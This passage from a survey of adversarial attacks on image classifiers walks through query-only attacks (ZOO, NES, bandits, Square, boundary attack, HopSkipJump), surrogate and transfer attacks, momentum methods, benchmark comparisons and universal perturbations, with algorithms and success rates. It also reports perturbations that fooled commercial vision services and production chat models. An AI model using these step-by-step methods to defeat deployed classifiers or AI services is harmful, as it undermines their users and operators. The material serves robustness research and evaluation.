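| Brendel-Bethge | 16 (4.7) | 7 (232) |
| σ-zero | 11 (0.7) | 5 (1.2) |

SparseFool's median perturbation size is 3,072, the total number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. Only the Brendel-Bethge attack came close to σ-zero, and it took almost 200 times as long on ImageNet.

Cinà and colleagues also tested σ-zero against attacks designed for a fixed L0 budget. σ-zero had the highest success rate, or tied for it, in 22 of the 26 combinations of model and budget in their main results. The exceptions were all three budgets on one CIFAR-10 model trained for L1 robustness and the smallest budget on one MNIST model. On the ordinary ImageNet network, σ-zero succeeded on 99.7% of images while changing at most 100 of the more than 150,000 values in each image.

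## Attacks that only query the model

A black-box attacker without a surrogate model can use only the target model's outputs. Class scores shift slightly with every small change to the image, so the attacker can use them to estimate a gradient. A label alone provides much less information and requires a different method. Every query counted below is one forward pass.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

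The most direct method is to nudge one pixel value up and down and see how much the output changes. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO* (short for zeroth-order optimisation), used this finite-difference formula:

gᵢ ≈ (F(x + h·eᵢ) − F(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

F is the quantity the attacker wants to change, eᵢ is 1 at value i and 0 everywhere else, and h is 0.0001. Each value takes two queries, so one full gradient takes 2 × 3,072 = 6,144 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 536,406 for an Inception v3 input of 299 by 299 pixels.

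ZOO minimises the same objective as the Carlini-Wagner attack. The service returns probabilities but not logits, so ZOO uses the logarithms of the probabilities. This leaves the objective unchanged, because the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two logits. To save queries, ZOO estimates the gradient for only 128 randomly chosen values at a time and updates those. On ImageNet it also optimises a perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarges it to the size of the image, which reduces the number of unknowns from 268,203 to 3,072.

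On CIFAR-10, ZOO's untargeted attack always succeeded, and its perturbations had an average L2 size of 0.20, compared with 0.18 for the white-box Carlini-Wagner attack. On 150 ImageNet images, ZOO succeeded 88.9% of the time with an average size of 1.20, while the white-box attack always succeeded with an average of 0.37. Chen and colleagues report running times instead of query counts, but their limit of 1,500 rounds on ImageNet amounts to 384,000 queries per image. A targeted attack that made Inception v3 label a bagel "grand piano" first succeeded after about 3.9 million queries.

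An attacker can get a usable estimate from far fewer queries by changing all the pixels at once. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, did this with natural evolution strategies (NES). They draw m images of Gaussian noise, u₁ to uₘ, and compute

g ≈ (1 / 2mσ) Σⱼ (F(x + σuⱼ) − F(x − σuⱼ)) uⱼ

with σ = 0.001. Each difference measures how steeply F rises in one random direction, and the sum gives the steeper directions more weight. The parts of these directions that lie along the true gradient add up, while the rest partly cancels out. With 25 pairs, an estimate takes 50 queries. The attack then runs PGD with the sign of the estimate.

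Even a very rough estimate like this is enough. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, gave FGSM the correct sign for a random 20% of the pixel values and a random sign for the rest. With an L∞ budget of 0.05, this still made the classifier mislabel more than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet images. The linear argument for FGSM explains why. If all weights have the same magnitude, the correct fifth of the signs moves the score a fifth as far as a perfect perturbation would. With 268,203 values, that is about 100 times as far as purely random signs typically move it.

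NES reached the chosen label on 99.2% of 1,000 ImageNet images, with an L∞ budget of 0.05 and a median of 11,550 queries. Ilyas and colleagues allowed each attack up to a million queries. They also tested an attack for cases where the attacker sees only the top class and its probability. It starts from a picture of the target class and moves it towards the original, keeping the target class on top. It succeeded on 93.6% of images, with a median of 49,624 queries. With a budget of 0.1, the same approach made Google's Cloud Vision service label a photograph of skiers "dog".

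### Using earlier gradients as a prior

*Prior Convictions* also proves that NES is almost equivalent to a least-squares estimate, which is the best available to an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient in advance. Reducing the number of queries further therefore requires prior knowledge, and Ilyas and colleagues found two kinds. First, gradients at successive steps of an attack point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 (identical directions would give 1). Second, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, so the attacker can estimate one value for each tile of 6 by 6 pixels, which leaves 36 times fewer unknowns.

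Their attack borrows from bandit problems, in which a player learns only the payoff of the move just made. It maintains a running guess v of the gradient and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random direction u and form two variations of the guess, v + δu and v − δu.
2. Move the image slightly along each variation and query the loss at both points.
3. Shift v towards the variation that gave the higher loss, in proportion to the difference.
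4. Move the image one step along v, and keep v for the next round.

Each round takes only two queries because v carries over the results of earlier rounds. The table compares untargeted L∞ attacks on Inception v3, using 10,000 ImageNet images and at most 10,000 queries per image.

| Attack | Failure rate | Mean queries on its own successes | Mean queries on images where NES succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
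| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| Bandits, earlier gradients only | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
| Bandits, earlier gradients and tiles | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 |

On the images where NES succeeded, the version with earlier gradients needed 30% fewer queries than NES. Its mean over all its own successes is slightly higher than that of NES because it includes many harder images on which NES failed.

### The Square attack

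Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, dropped the gradient estimate altogether. Their attack uses random search: it proposes a change, queries the model, and keeps the change if the correct class's lead over its strongest rival shrinks. The L∞ version works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which raises or lowers each colour channel by the full budget ε.
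2. Pick a square at a random position.
3. For each colour channel, choose at random whether to raise or lower the whole square, and set the perturbation there to +ε or −ε.
4. Query the model, and undo the change if the lead hasn't shrunk.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the label changes or the queries run out, using smaller squares as the run goes on.

On a 224 by 224 image, the squares start at about 50 pixels wide and end at 3. The L2 version has to keep the perturbation's total size constant, so it removes the perturbation from one square window and uses the freed amount in another.

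The attack needs no gradient because it only compares the scores of two images. These images differ by a large change, so a loss that is flat or jagged at small scales has little effect on the comparison, though it can ruin a finite-difference estimate. The search is also reduced because successful L∞ perturbations usually change almost every pixel value by the full ε, so the attack only has to choose whether to add or subtract ε.

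The shape of the patches suits convolutional networks, whose first layer slides a small square filter over the image. A filter responds most when all the pixels under it change. A square (or the nearest thing to one) fully covers the most filter positions for a given number of pixels. For example, 36 changed pixels fully cover 16 positions of a 3 by 3 filter when arranged as a 6 by 6 square, but only 10 when arranged as a 3 by 12 strip. Scattered pixels usually cover none.

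Andriushchenko and colleagues tested these choices on ResNet-50, another ImageNet network. Changing randomly scattered pixels, each with its own random sign, took 401 queries on average. Squares with independent signs took 153, and squares with one sign per colour channel took 73. Every version succeeded on all the images.

They also compared the attack with bandits and with SignHunter, which estimates only the signs of the gradient. The next table gives the failure rate, then the mean and median number of queries over successful attacks. All the attacks were untargeted and were run on 1,000 ImageNet images, with an L∞ budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries.

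| Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 3.4%; 957; 218 | 1.4%; 727; 136 | 2.0%; 394; 36 |
| SignHunter | 1.0%; 471; 95 | 0.1%; 129; 39 | 0.3%; 95; 43 |
| Square | 0.3%; 197; 24 | 0.0%; 73; 11 | 0.0%; 31; 1 |

The median of 1 on VGG-16 means that the initial stripes alone were enough for at least half of the images.

With more queries, the Square attack can match white-box attacks. On the adversarially trained MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues, with an L∞ budget of 0.3, 50 runs of up to 20,000 queries for each image left a robust accuracy of 88.25%, while the best white-box result was 88.13%. Under L2, where that type of network masks its gradients, PGD with 100 restarts left a robust accuracy of 36.0% at a budget of 2.5, while one run of the Square attack left 2.4%. This is why the attack is useful even to researchers with full access to a model,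 and why it became part of AutoAttack, which a later section covers.

### Walking along the boundary with labels only

If the model returns only a label, a small change to the image usually leaves the output unchanged, so finite differences are zero. Ilyas and colleagues instead build a score from labels by adding random noise to the image 50 times and counting how often the model returns the target label. Each NES estimate then takes 2,500 queries instead of 50. The targeted attack succeeded on 90% of 100 ImageNet images with the same L∞ budget of 0.05, but it took a median of 2.7 million queries.

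The boundary attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced, starts from an image that already has a wrong label and brings it closer to the original. For an untargeted attack, the starting image is random noise. For a targeted one, it is a real picture of the target class. The attack then repeats these steps:

1. Take a random sideways step that leaves the distance to the original unchanged.
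2. If the label is still wrong, take a small step straight towards the original.
3. Keep the new image if its label is still wrong, and otherwise go back to the previous one.

The attack adjusts both step lengths as it runs. If the boundary is almost flat at the scale of a sideways step, about half of these steps should leave the image misclassified. When far fewer do, the attack shortens the sideways step. It also shortens the step towards the original image when too few of those steps succeed, and it has converged once that step length is close to zero.

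The final perturbations were about as small as those of white-box attacks. Brendel and colleagues report median squared distances per pixel value, which convert to L2 sizes of 0.13 on CIFAR-10 and 0.12 on ResNet-50, compared with 0.15 and 0.18 for the Carlini-Wagner attack. Defensive distillation barely helped against Brendel and colleagues' attack, which doesn't use the gradients that distillation masks. On CIFAR-10, distillation raised the median only from 0.13 to 0.20.

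The attack needed about 1.2 million queries per image on ResNet-50, compared with 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes for the Carlini-Wagner attack. An attacker who only wants a change that people won't notice can stop much earlier. In one targeted example, after about 10,000 queries, a picture that the model still labelled "dalmatian" looked entirely like a tiger cat.

### HopSkipJump

The boundary attack throws away every step that ends on the wrong side, although each of these also contains information about where the boundary lies. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used both kinds of answer to estimate the direction of the gradient. One round of their attack has four steps:

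1. Run a binary search along the line between the current misclassified image and the original, ending just on the misclassified side of the boundary.
2. From there, take B tiny steps in random directions u₁ to u_B, and query the label after each. Let φⱼ be 1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is correct.
3. Estimate the direction that leads away from the correct class: v = (1 / (B − 1)) Σⱼ (φⱼ − φ̄) uⱼ, where φ̄ is the average of all the φⱼ.
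4. Move the image along v, halving the length of the move until the label is wrong.

The next binary search brings the image back towards the original, usually to a closer point on the boundary. This step is essential because the estimate works only near the boundary. Farther away, all B labels would be the same, every φⱼ would equal the average, and the estimate would be zero. On CIFAR-10, most of the queries go into estimating the direction, since the first estimate takes 100 queries and later ones take more, while the search takes about 18.

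The table gives the median L2 size of the perturbations that three untargeted attacks reached after a given number of queries. Opt, by Cheng and others, searches for the direction in which the decision boundary is nearest.

| Dataset and attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, boundary attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10, Opt | 2.07 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
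| CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, boundary attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| ImageNet, Opt | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| ImageNet, HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

The ImageNet figures come from only 100 images in ten classes, but HopSkipJump's lead is large at every point. Under L∞, about 70% of its CIFAR-10 examples were within 8/255 of the original after 1,000 queries, a result that took the boundary attack 20,000. Targeted attacks remained much harder, with a median L2 size of 10.95 on ImageNet after 20,000 queries.

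Chen and colleagues note that Google's vision service accepted 1,800 requests a minute at the time. At that rate, an attack that needs 20,000 queries takes 11 minutes, and one that needs 1.2 million takes 11 hours.

### How query counts can flatter an attack

Most papers limit the number of queries and report the mean number used in successful attacks, so an attack can improve its mean by failing on difficult images. In the *Prior Convictions* results for L2 attacks on VGG-16, the bandit attack averaged 594 queries and failed on 17.2% of the images, while NES averaged 1,244 and failed on 11.6%. If each failure counts as the full 10,000 queries, the means become 2,212 and 2,260, and the bandit attack's twofold advantage almost disappears.

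The same measure can also make a strong attack look weak. Under L2 on Inception v3, the Square attack averaged 1,100 queries and SimBA averaged 651, but SimBA failed on 35.5% of the images and Square on 7.1%. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore recomputed the means using only the images on which every attack they compared had succeeded, and got 352 for Square and 647 for SimBA. This comparison is fairer, but it leaves out the hard images, where the attacks may differ most.

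A median over successes has the same problem and also hides the slow cases. For example, the Square attack on VGG-16 has a median of 1 query but a mean of 31. Including failures and counting each as more queries than any success is better, and gives a meaningful median as long as the attack succeeds on more than half of the images. A plot of the success rate against the number of queries is better still, because it needs no special rule for failures and shows the results for every query limit at once.

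Label-only attacks can nearly always produce some misclassified image, so papers report how its distance from the original falls as queries increase. The ranking of attacks can then depend on the number of queries at which they are compared. On CIFAR-10, Opt's perturbations are much smaller than the boundary attack's after 5,000 queries but slightly larger after 20,000. The boundary attack's poor results on ImageNet are also partly due to the query limit, since its perturbations were much smaller after 1.2 million queries in the original tests.

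Chen and colleagues found that targeted HopSkipJump matches the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 after 5,000 to 10,000 queries. However, they compared their own median with an average of 0.33 from Carlini and Wagner's paper. A few difficult images can raise an average without affecting the median, so this comparison probably favours HopSkipJump.

Query counts also leave out the queries used to tune an attack. Ilyas and colleagues chose the settings for both NES and bandits by trying many combinations on Inception v3. A real attacker would have to make extra queries to do the same or accept worse settings.

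### Which attacks lead now

Many of these problems disappear when one team runs all the attacks on the same models and images. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 query attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with targeted and untargeted versions under L2 and L∞. It measured success rate and the mean and median number of queries. Overall, MCG performed best when the model returned scores, closely followed by PRGF, and CISA performed best when it returned only labels.

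All three combine queries with a surrogate model, whose gradients guide the search. The other attacks in this section lack this information, and the query count doesn't include the work of training the surrogate. Among score-based attacks without a surrogate, Square was the best random search and SignHunter the best gradient estimator. Among attacks that use only the predicted label, RayS was the best random search.

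The success of a query attack also depends on the model and the image. Zheng and colleagues found newer architectures such as ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 harder to attack with queries than ResNet-50 and VGG-19, on which many of the older results are based. According to Liang, Liu and Pun (2026), in *OTI*, photographs with a small main object or weak texture are easier to attack, so a small test set can make an attack look better or worse than it is.

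The benchmark covers attacks published up to 2023, so it does not rank the newest label-only methods. One of these, *ADBA* (2024), avoids most of the queries that earlier attacks use to locate the boundary exactly. It compares two directions by moving the image the same distance along each. If only one of the two resulting images gets a wrong label, its direction is better. In tests on six image classifiers, this raised the success rate under a limited number of queries. Liang and colleagues chose ADBA and TtBA, a label-only attack from 2025, to represent query attacks in their experiments, but did not compare them with CISA or HopSkipJump. CISA's lead in *BlackboxBench* therefore remains the best evidence from a shared test, though it may be out of date.

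## Perturbations that transfer between models and between images

An adversarial example made on one model often fools others too, even if they have a different architecture or were trained on different data. This property, called transferability, makes attacks through a surrogate model possible. Szegedy and colleagues noticed it in 2013, when altered MNIST digits fooled networks trained on a separate part of the dataset.

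### Why adversarial examples transfer

The simplest explanation for transfer between models is that models trained for the same task learn similar functions. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, shows two linear classifiers trained on different subsets of MNIST threes and sevens. Their weights look similar, and because the best perturbation against a linear classifier depends only on its weights, a perturbation that fools one will usually fool the other.

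Goodfellow and colleagues had applied the same reasoning to deep networks in 2014. Liu and colleagues tested it on five ImageNet networks and found that the gradients of different networks at the same image were almost at right angles. This counts against a strict version of the explanation, but a small alignment may still matter. Two random directions in a space of 150,528 values typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.003, so a cosine of 0.03 would look like zero but be ten times what is expected by chance. The query attacks showed that even a very rough estimate of the gradient can be enough to fool a classifier.

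The networks' decision boundaries were much more alike than their gradients. Liu and colleagues moved one photograph of an anemone fish along VGG-16's gradient and in a random direction. In the plane defined by these two directions, the region with the correct label had nearly the same outline for all five networks, and it was narrower along the gradient than along the random direction. VGG-16's region also had a small hole that the other networks lacked. A perturbation that ends in such a hole fools only VGG-16, which may be why very small perturbations transferred poorly. This evidence comes from one plane through one image, so it illustrates the explanation rather than proving it.

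*RobustBlack* (2024) lists several other explanations, most of them compatible with this one. For example, models may rely on the same "non-robust features", patterns that help predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. Results conflict on whether adversarial examples transfer better from flat regions of the loss, where the loss stays high for all nearby images.

Transfer can fail because models that give an image the same label can rely on different parts of it. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation* (2025), for example, ResNet-18 recognises a snake mainly by its belly, while Swin focuses on its head and tail. Swin is a vision transformer, a type of network that divides the image into patches and weighs the relations between them. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) cites Katzir and Elovici's finding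 that an attacker can hardly ever predict whether a particular image will transfer to an unseen model. Transfer rates are averages, so an attacker can infer little from them about any single image.

### Training a surrogate on the target's answers

An attacker who can query the target can train a surrogate to imitate it. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, did this using only the target's labels:

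1. Collect a few images of the right kind, such as ten examples of each digit.
2. Query the target for the label of each image.
3. Train the surrogate on these images and labels.
4. For each image x, compute the gradient of the surrogate's output for the target's label, and add the new image x + λ · sign(gradient) to the set, with λ = 0.1.
5. Go back to step 2 with the larger set.

The new images lie in directions where the surrogate's output changes quickly, so the target's labels for them help locate the decision boundary. Random noise images were useless for this. The set doubles each round, so 100 initial images lead to 6,400 queries after six rounds.

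The first target was a digit classifier that the company MetaMind had trained automatically on MNIST, with an accuracy of 94.97%. One surrogate started from 150 MNIST test images and reached an accuracy of 81.20%. Another started from 100 digits that the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad and reached only 67.00%. FGSM examples made on these surrogates with an ε of 0.3 caused error rates of 84.24% and 78.72% on MetaMind's classifier. Against classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, examples made on a linear surrogate trained with 800 queries caused error rates of 96.19% and 88.94%. These rates include the roughly 8% of the 10,000 test images that each service misclassified without any attack.

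Transfer also depends heavily on the perturbation budget. On a target that Papernot and colleagues had trained themselves, 22% of the examples transferred at an ε of 0.25 and 85% at 0.5. At an ε of 0.4, the transfer rate ranged from 43% to 76% across nine surrogate architectures, though they describe the architecture's effect as limited. The rate was highest when the surrogate had the same architecture as the target.

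Attacks from a surrogate can also reveal gradient masking. Papernot and colleagues trained a target on FGSM examples with an ε of 0.15, then attacked it using FGSM with an ε of 0.3. The attack succeeded on 10.1% of images when it used the target's own gradients and on 38.5% when it used a surrogate's. An attacker with less access should not do better, so the target's gradients must have been misleading. After training with an ε of 0.3, both attacks succeeded on only about 1% of images, though Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained this way have no robustness against PGD.

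### Attacking several models at once

Liu and colleagues avoided queries altogether by attacking several public models together, reasoning that an image that fools all of them probably exploits something they share with the target. For a target label t they minimised

−log( Σₖ αₖ pₖ(x + δ) )

where pₖ is the probability that model k gives to t and the weights αₖ are equal and add up to 1. They put no penalty on the size of the perturbation and controlled it only through the optimiser's step size.

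The table shows results on 100 ImageNet photographs that all five networks had classified correctly. In each row, one network is the unknown target. "Best single surrogate" is whichever of the other four worked best against it.

| Target | Accuracy, best single surrogate | Accuracy, other four together | Chosen label reached, best single surrogate | Chosen label reached, other four together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
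| ResNet-152 | 19% | 0% | 4% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 13% | 1% | 2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 17% | 2% | 3% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 19% | 6% | 2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 5% | 5% | 1% | 11% |

Attacking four networks together reduced accuracy on a network outside the four to at most 6%, and made it possible for a chosen label to transfer. The perturbations were large, however. The untargeted ones had a root-mean-square distortion of about 17 on the 0-to-255 scale (an L2 size of about 26 on the 0-to-1 scale), compared with about 23 for those made on a single surrogate. The targeted ones made on four networks reached about 30. The usual L∞ budget for transfer attacks, 16/255, allows a root-mean-square distortion of at most 16.

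Liu and colleagues also submitted targeted examples to Clarifai, a commercial service with unknown training data and a different set of labels. Clarifai gave 76% of the examples made on four networks labels unrelated to the picture, and 18% labels close to the target. For examples made on VGG-16 alone, the figures were 57% and 2%. The researchers judged by eye whether a label was unrelated to the picture or close to the target.

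### Momentum

The basic iterative method, which applies FGSM repeatedly, is a stronger white-box attack than FGSM but transfers less well. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) compares this to overfitting. The attacker in effect trains the image on the surrogate model, and more steps fit it more closely to that model's peculiarities. By the same analogy, attacking several models is like training on more data, and momentum might help here as it does in ordinary training.

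Their momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM) keeps a running sum g of past gradients. With T steps and a budget of ε, it works as follows:

1. Start from the original image, with g = 0 and a step size of α = ε/T.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image and divide it by its L1 norm, so that large gradients don't dominate the sum.
3. Update the sum: g ← μ · g + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁.
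4. Move the image: x ← x + α · sign(g).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until T steps are complete.

The decay factor μ sets how much weight the attack gives to past gradients. At μ = 0 the attack is the basic iterative method. Transfer was best at about μ = 1, where all past gradients have equal weight. The next table gives success rates for examples made on Inception v3, with an ε of 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, 10 steps for the iterative attacks and 1,000 images that every network had classified correctly. The last target in the table is a network trained on adversarial examples from several other models.

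| Attack | Inception v3 (surrogate) | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 25.3% | 11.3% |
| Basic iterative method | 100% | 22.8% | 16.2% | 7.5% |
| MI-FGSM | 100% | 48.8% | 35.6% | 15.1% |

Dong and colleagues attribute momentum's better transfer to a more stable search direction, which helps the search leave poor local maxima. They also mention that the cause may be a larger perturbation in L2. Suppose each step moves a pixel by 1.6 levels, and the pixel's gradient is positive in seven steps out of ten and negative in three. The basic method moves the pixel by a net 4 × 1.6 = 6.4 levels, while momentum may keep the sign constant and move it the full 16. Both perturbations are within the L∞ budget, so a comparison at equal ε does not show the difference in L2 size.

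Momentum and several surrogates work well together. MI-FGSM run on three other networks fooled Inception v3 on 87.9% of images when the attack averaged the networks' logits, 83.3% when it averaged their probabilities and 81.9% when it averaged their losses. Against adversarially trained targets, the success rate with six surrogates was between 23% and 40%, though two of the six were also adversarially trained. Dong and colleagues won both attack competitions at the 2017 NIPS machine learning conference with this method.

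### Later ways to improve transfer

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than a hundred transfer attacks, many of which build on MI-FGSM.

**Varied-input attacks** transform the image at random before computing each gradient, which discourages perturbations that work only at one exact scale or position. The method in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) resizes and pads the image. Combined with momentum, it had an average success rate of 73.0% against leading defences and official baselines from the 2017 competition, compared with 66.4% for MI-FGSM. Later versions shift the image, mix in a little of a picture from another class, or cut the image into blocks and shuffle and rotate them.

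The surrogate model's gradient at a single point can reflect a local quirk, so variance tuning corrects it using the average gradient at random points nearby. Other methods penalise steep gradients so that the attack ends in a flat region of high loss, where a slightly different model would probably also give a high loss. In *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) object to the sign step because it may never settle on a maximum. Their attack, AdaMI, instead scales each pixel's step by its past momentum. They prove that AdaMI converges for convex problems, but a deep network's loss is not convex.

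Networks may be more alike in their middle layers than in their final scores, so some attacks alter the features in those layers. The feature importance-aware attack repeatedly hides random parts of the image and averages the resulting gradients to find which features support the correct label. It then searches for a perturbation that suppresses those features.

The attacker can train a second network, called a generator, that takes an image and outputs a perturbation. Training takes a lot of computation, but each new image then needs only one forward pass. A generator can also work on kinds of images it wasn't trained on. In *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (2022), a generator trained on four ImageNet networks, with an L∞ limit of 10 levels, reduced a bird classifier's accuracy to 29.2%, but a house-number classifier was still 85.9% accurate.

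### A benchmark of transfer attacks

Wang and colleagues also tested these attacks under the same conditions. They add two groups to the four above, attacks that modify the surrogate and attacks that use several surrogates. They attacked four convolutional networks, four vision transformers and five defences, using 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. Perturbations were limited to an L∞ size of 16/255, with 10 steps for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones. Most attacks used ResNet-50 as the surrogate, but the multi-surrogate attacks used all four convolutional networks.

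The published averages include results on the surrogate models, which favours attacks that use several surrogates. The last column of the table therefore averages only the results for the transformers and defences.

| Class | Best untargeted attack | Published average, 13 models | Average, transformers and defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, one surrogate | MI-FGSM | 38.3% | 27.7% |
| Baseline, four surrogates | MI-FGSM with plain averaging | 66.8% | 52.2% |
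| Gradients | MEF | 77.5% | 69.7% |
| Varied inputs | OPS | 91.2% | 87.7% |
| Inner features | BFA | 71.6% | 61.7% |
| Generators | LTP | 75.1% | 64.4% |
| Modified surrogate | DRA | 86.4% | 82.2% |
| Several surrogates | MBA | 74.1% | 63.0% |

OPS, which averages over many random transformations and perturbations, was clearly the strongest attack. With one surrogate model, it beat every attack that used four. But it may have used far more computation, because all the iterative attacks had the same number of steps and some compute many gradients per step. Wang and colleagues ask future papers to report how much computation each attack uses.

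Some of the success rates count every image that the target mislabels after the attack, including images it already mislabeled before the attack. Against the adversarially trained network, the basic iterative method scored 39.7%, MI-FGSM 40.6% and most other attacks between 40% and 50%. Most of these errors were probably on images that the network would have misclassified anyway.

Many earlier claims of progress proved unreliable in the benchmark. Of the 21 gradient-based attacks listed after variance tuning, ten transferred less well than it did, and three were worse than plain MI-FGSM. Wang and colleagues blame unfair comparisons in the original papers, which often left out strong older methods. For example, several papers on attacks that vary the input compared them with gradient-based attacks, which are usually weaker. Wang and colleagues also criticise evaluations that never save the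 adversarial images as ordinary files, a step that would round the pixel values.

Some of the paper's conclusions don't match its figures. It states that adaptive weighting of surrogates beats plain averaging, but only one of the four adaptive methods it names scored higher, by 67.1% to 66.8%. It also names Everywhere, which was designed for targeted use, as the best targeted attack among those that vary the input. Everywhere averaged 41.3%, while L2T, which was designed for untargeted use, averaged 56.6%. Targeted attacks had almost no success against the adversarially trained network, except for OPS, which reached 45.2%.

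### The choice of surrogate and target

Transfer rates depend on the pair of models as much as on the attack. In the benchmark, MI-FGSM examples from ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16 57.9% of the time but the transformer ViT only 14.5%. A similar architecture doesn't always improve transfer. Liu and colleagues found that examples from VGG-16 transferred to ResNet-50 slightly better than examples from the larger ResNets.

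How the surrogate was trained can matter more. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (*Defense That Attacks*, 2025) trained 36 architectures adversarially and compared them with ordinary versions. They attacked eight surrogates with a momentum method that averages gradients along a path from a black image to the real one, again at a budget of 16/255. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 altered ImageNet images, so a lower figure means better transfer.

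| Surrogate | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Examples made on adversarially trained surrogates transferred better to both kinds of target, and by a wide margin to targets that were also adversarially trained. Low clean accuracy can't explain the 13.2%, because the same targets were 48.1% accurate on examples from ordinary surrogates. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training gives networks similar robust features and therefore a shared weakness. A defender who tests an adversarially trained model only with ordinary surrogates will overestimate its robustness. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for detectors of faked images, where a low transfer rate may only mean that the surrogate was a poor match for the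 target.

Perturbations can transfer to current commercial systems when the models are well matched. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes images that were made using several public CLIP models, which link pictures to text, and that fooled closed production models. Some still worked after being screenshotted. Given an original and its altered version side by side, Grok 4.2 and ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking both answered that the two images did not show the same person. These perturbations can be noticeable and have recognizable content. One meant to suggest Elon Musk smoking contained a visible figure with a cigarette and legible fragments of those words.

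### One perturbation for most images

A perturbation can also transfer between images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, set out to find such a universal perturbation, v. If f(x) is the label of image x, they required

‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ and f(x + v) ≠ f(x) for at least a share 1 − δ of images

where ξ is the budget and δ here is the share of images that may keep their label. The algorithm builds v from a set of training images:

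1. Start with v = 0.
2. Take the next image x. If v already changes its label, move on.
3. Otherwise use DeepFool to find the smallest extra perturbation that takes x + v across the decision boundary, and add it to v.
4. Project v onto the budget.
5. Go through the whole set repeatedly until v changes the label of the required share.

The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes, whether or not the original prediction was correct. The attack success rate covers only the images that the model originally classified correctly, and is the share of these that it now misclassifies. Suppose a model classifies seven of ten images correctly. A perturbation makes it misclassify five of those seven and corrects one of its three errors, but changes no other labels. The fooling rate is 60%, since six of the ten labels changed, while the attack success rate is five out of seven,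 or 71%.

The budgets were an L2 size of 2,000 and an L∞ size of 10 on the 0-to-255 scale, or 7.8 and 0.039 on the 0-to-1 scale. The L2 budget is about 4% of the average L2 norm of an ImageNet image, and for a 224 by 224 crop it allows an average change of about 5 levels per value. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed each perturbation from 10,000 training images and tested it on the 50,000 validation images. The last column shows how well the L∞ perturbation for each network worked on the other five.

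| Network | L2, same network | L∞, same network | L∞, other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% | 40–74% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% | 42–72% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% | 56–73% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% | 54–74% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% | 39–46% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% | 46–51% |

The attacker therefore needs neither the target model nor the image in advance. A perturbation computed on VGG-19 changed the predicted labels of more than half the images on every other network tested. The attacker also needs few training images. A perturbation computed for GoogLeNet from 500 images, fewer than one per class, fooled the network on more than 30% of new images.

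Most of the altered images received one of a few dominant labels, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues think occupy large regions of the space of images. Each network also has many universal perturbations. Shuffling the training images produced patterns that looked similar but had a cosine similarity of at most 0.1. This variety may help explain why it is hard to train a network to resist them. After VGG-F was trained for five more passes with a pool of ten such patterns, a new perturbation still fooled it on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7%.

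The original algorithm takes a lot of computation because it runs DeepFool on each image that v has not yet fooled. *Joint Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Interpretations* (2024) describes a generator by Hayes and others that learns to produce many universal perturbations instead of one. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) surveys other methods that need little or no data. One uses only a few images to find the directions that most change the features in a network's inner layers, and another, Fast Feature Fool, uses no training images.

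## Patches, physical objects, and changes of shape, colour or content

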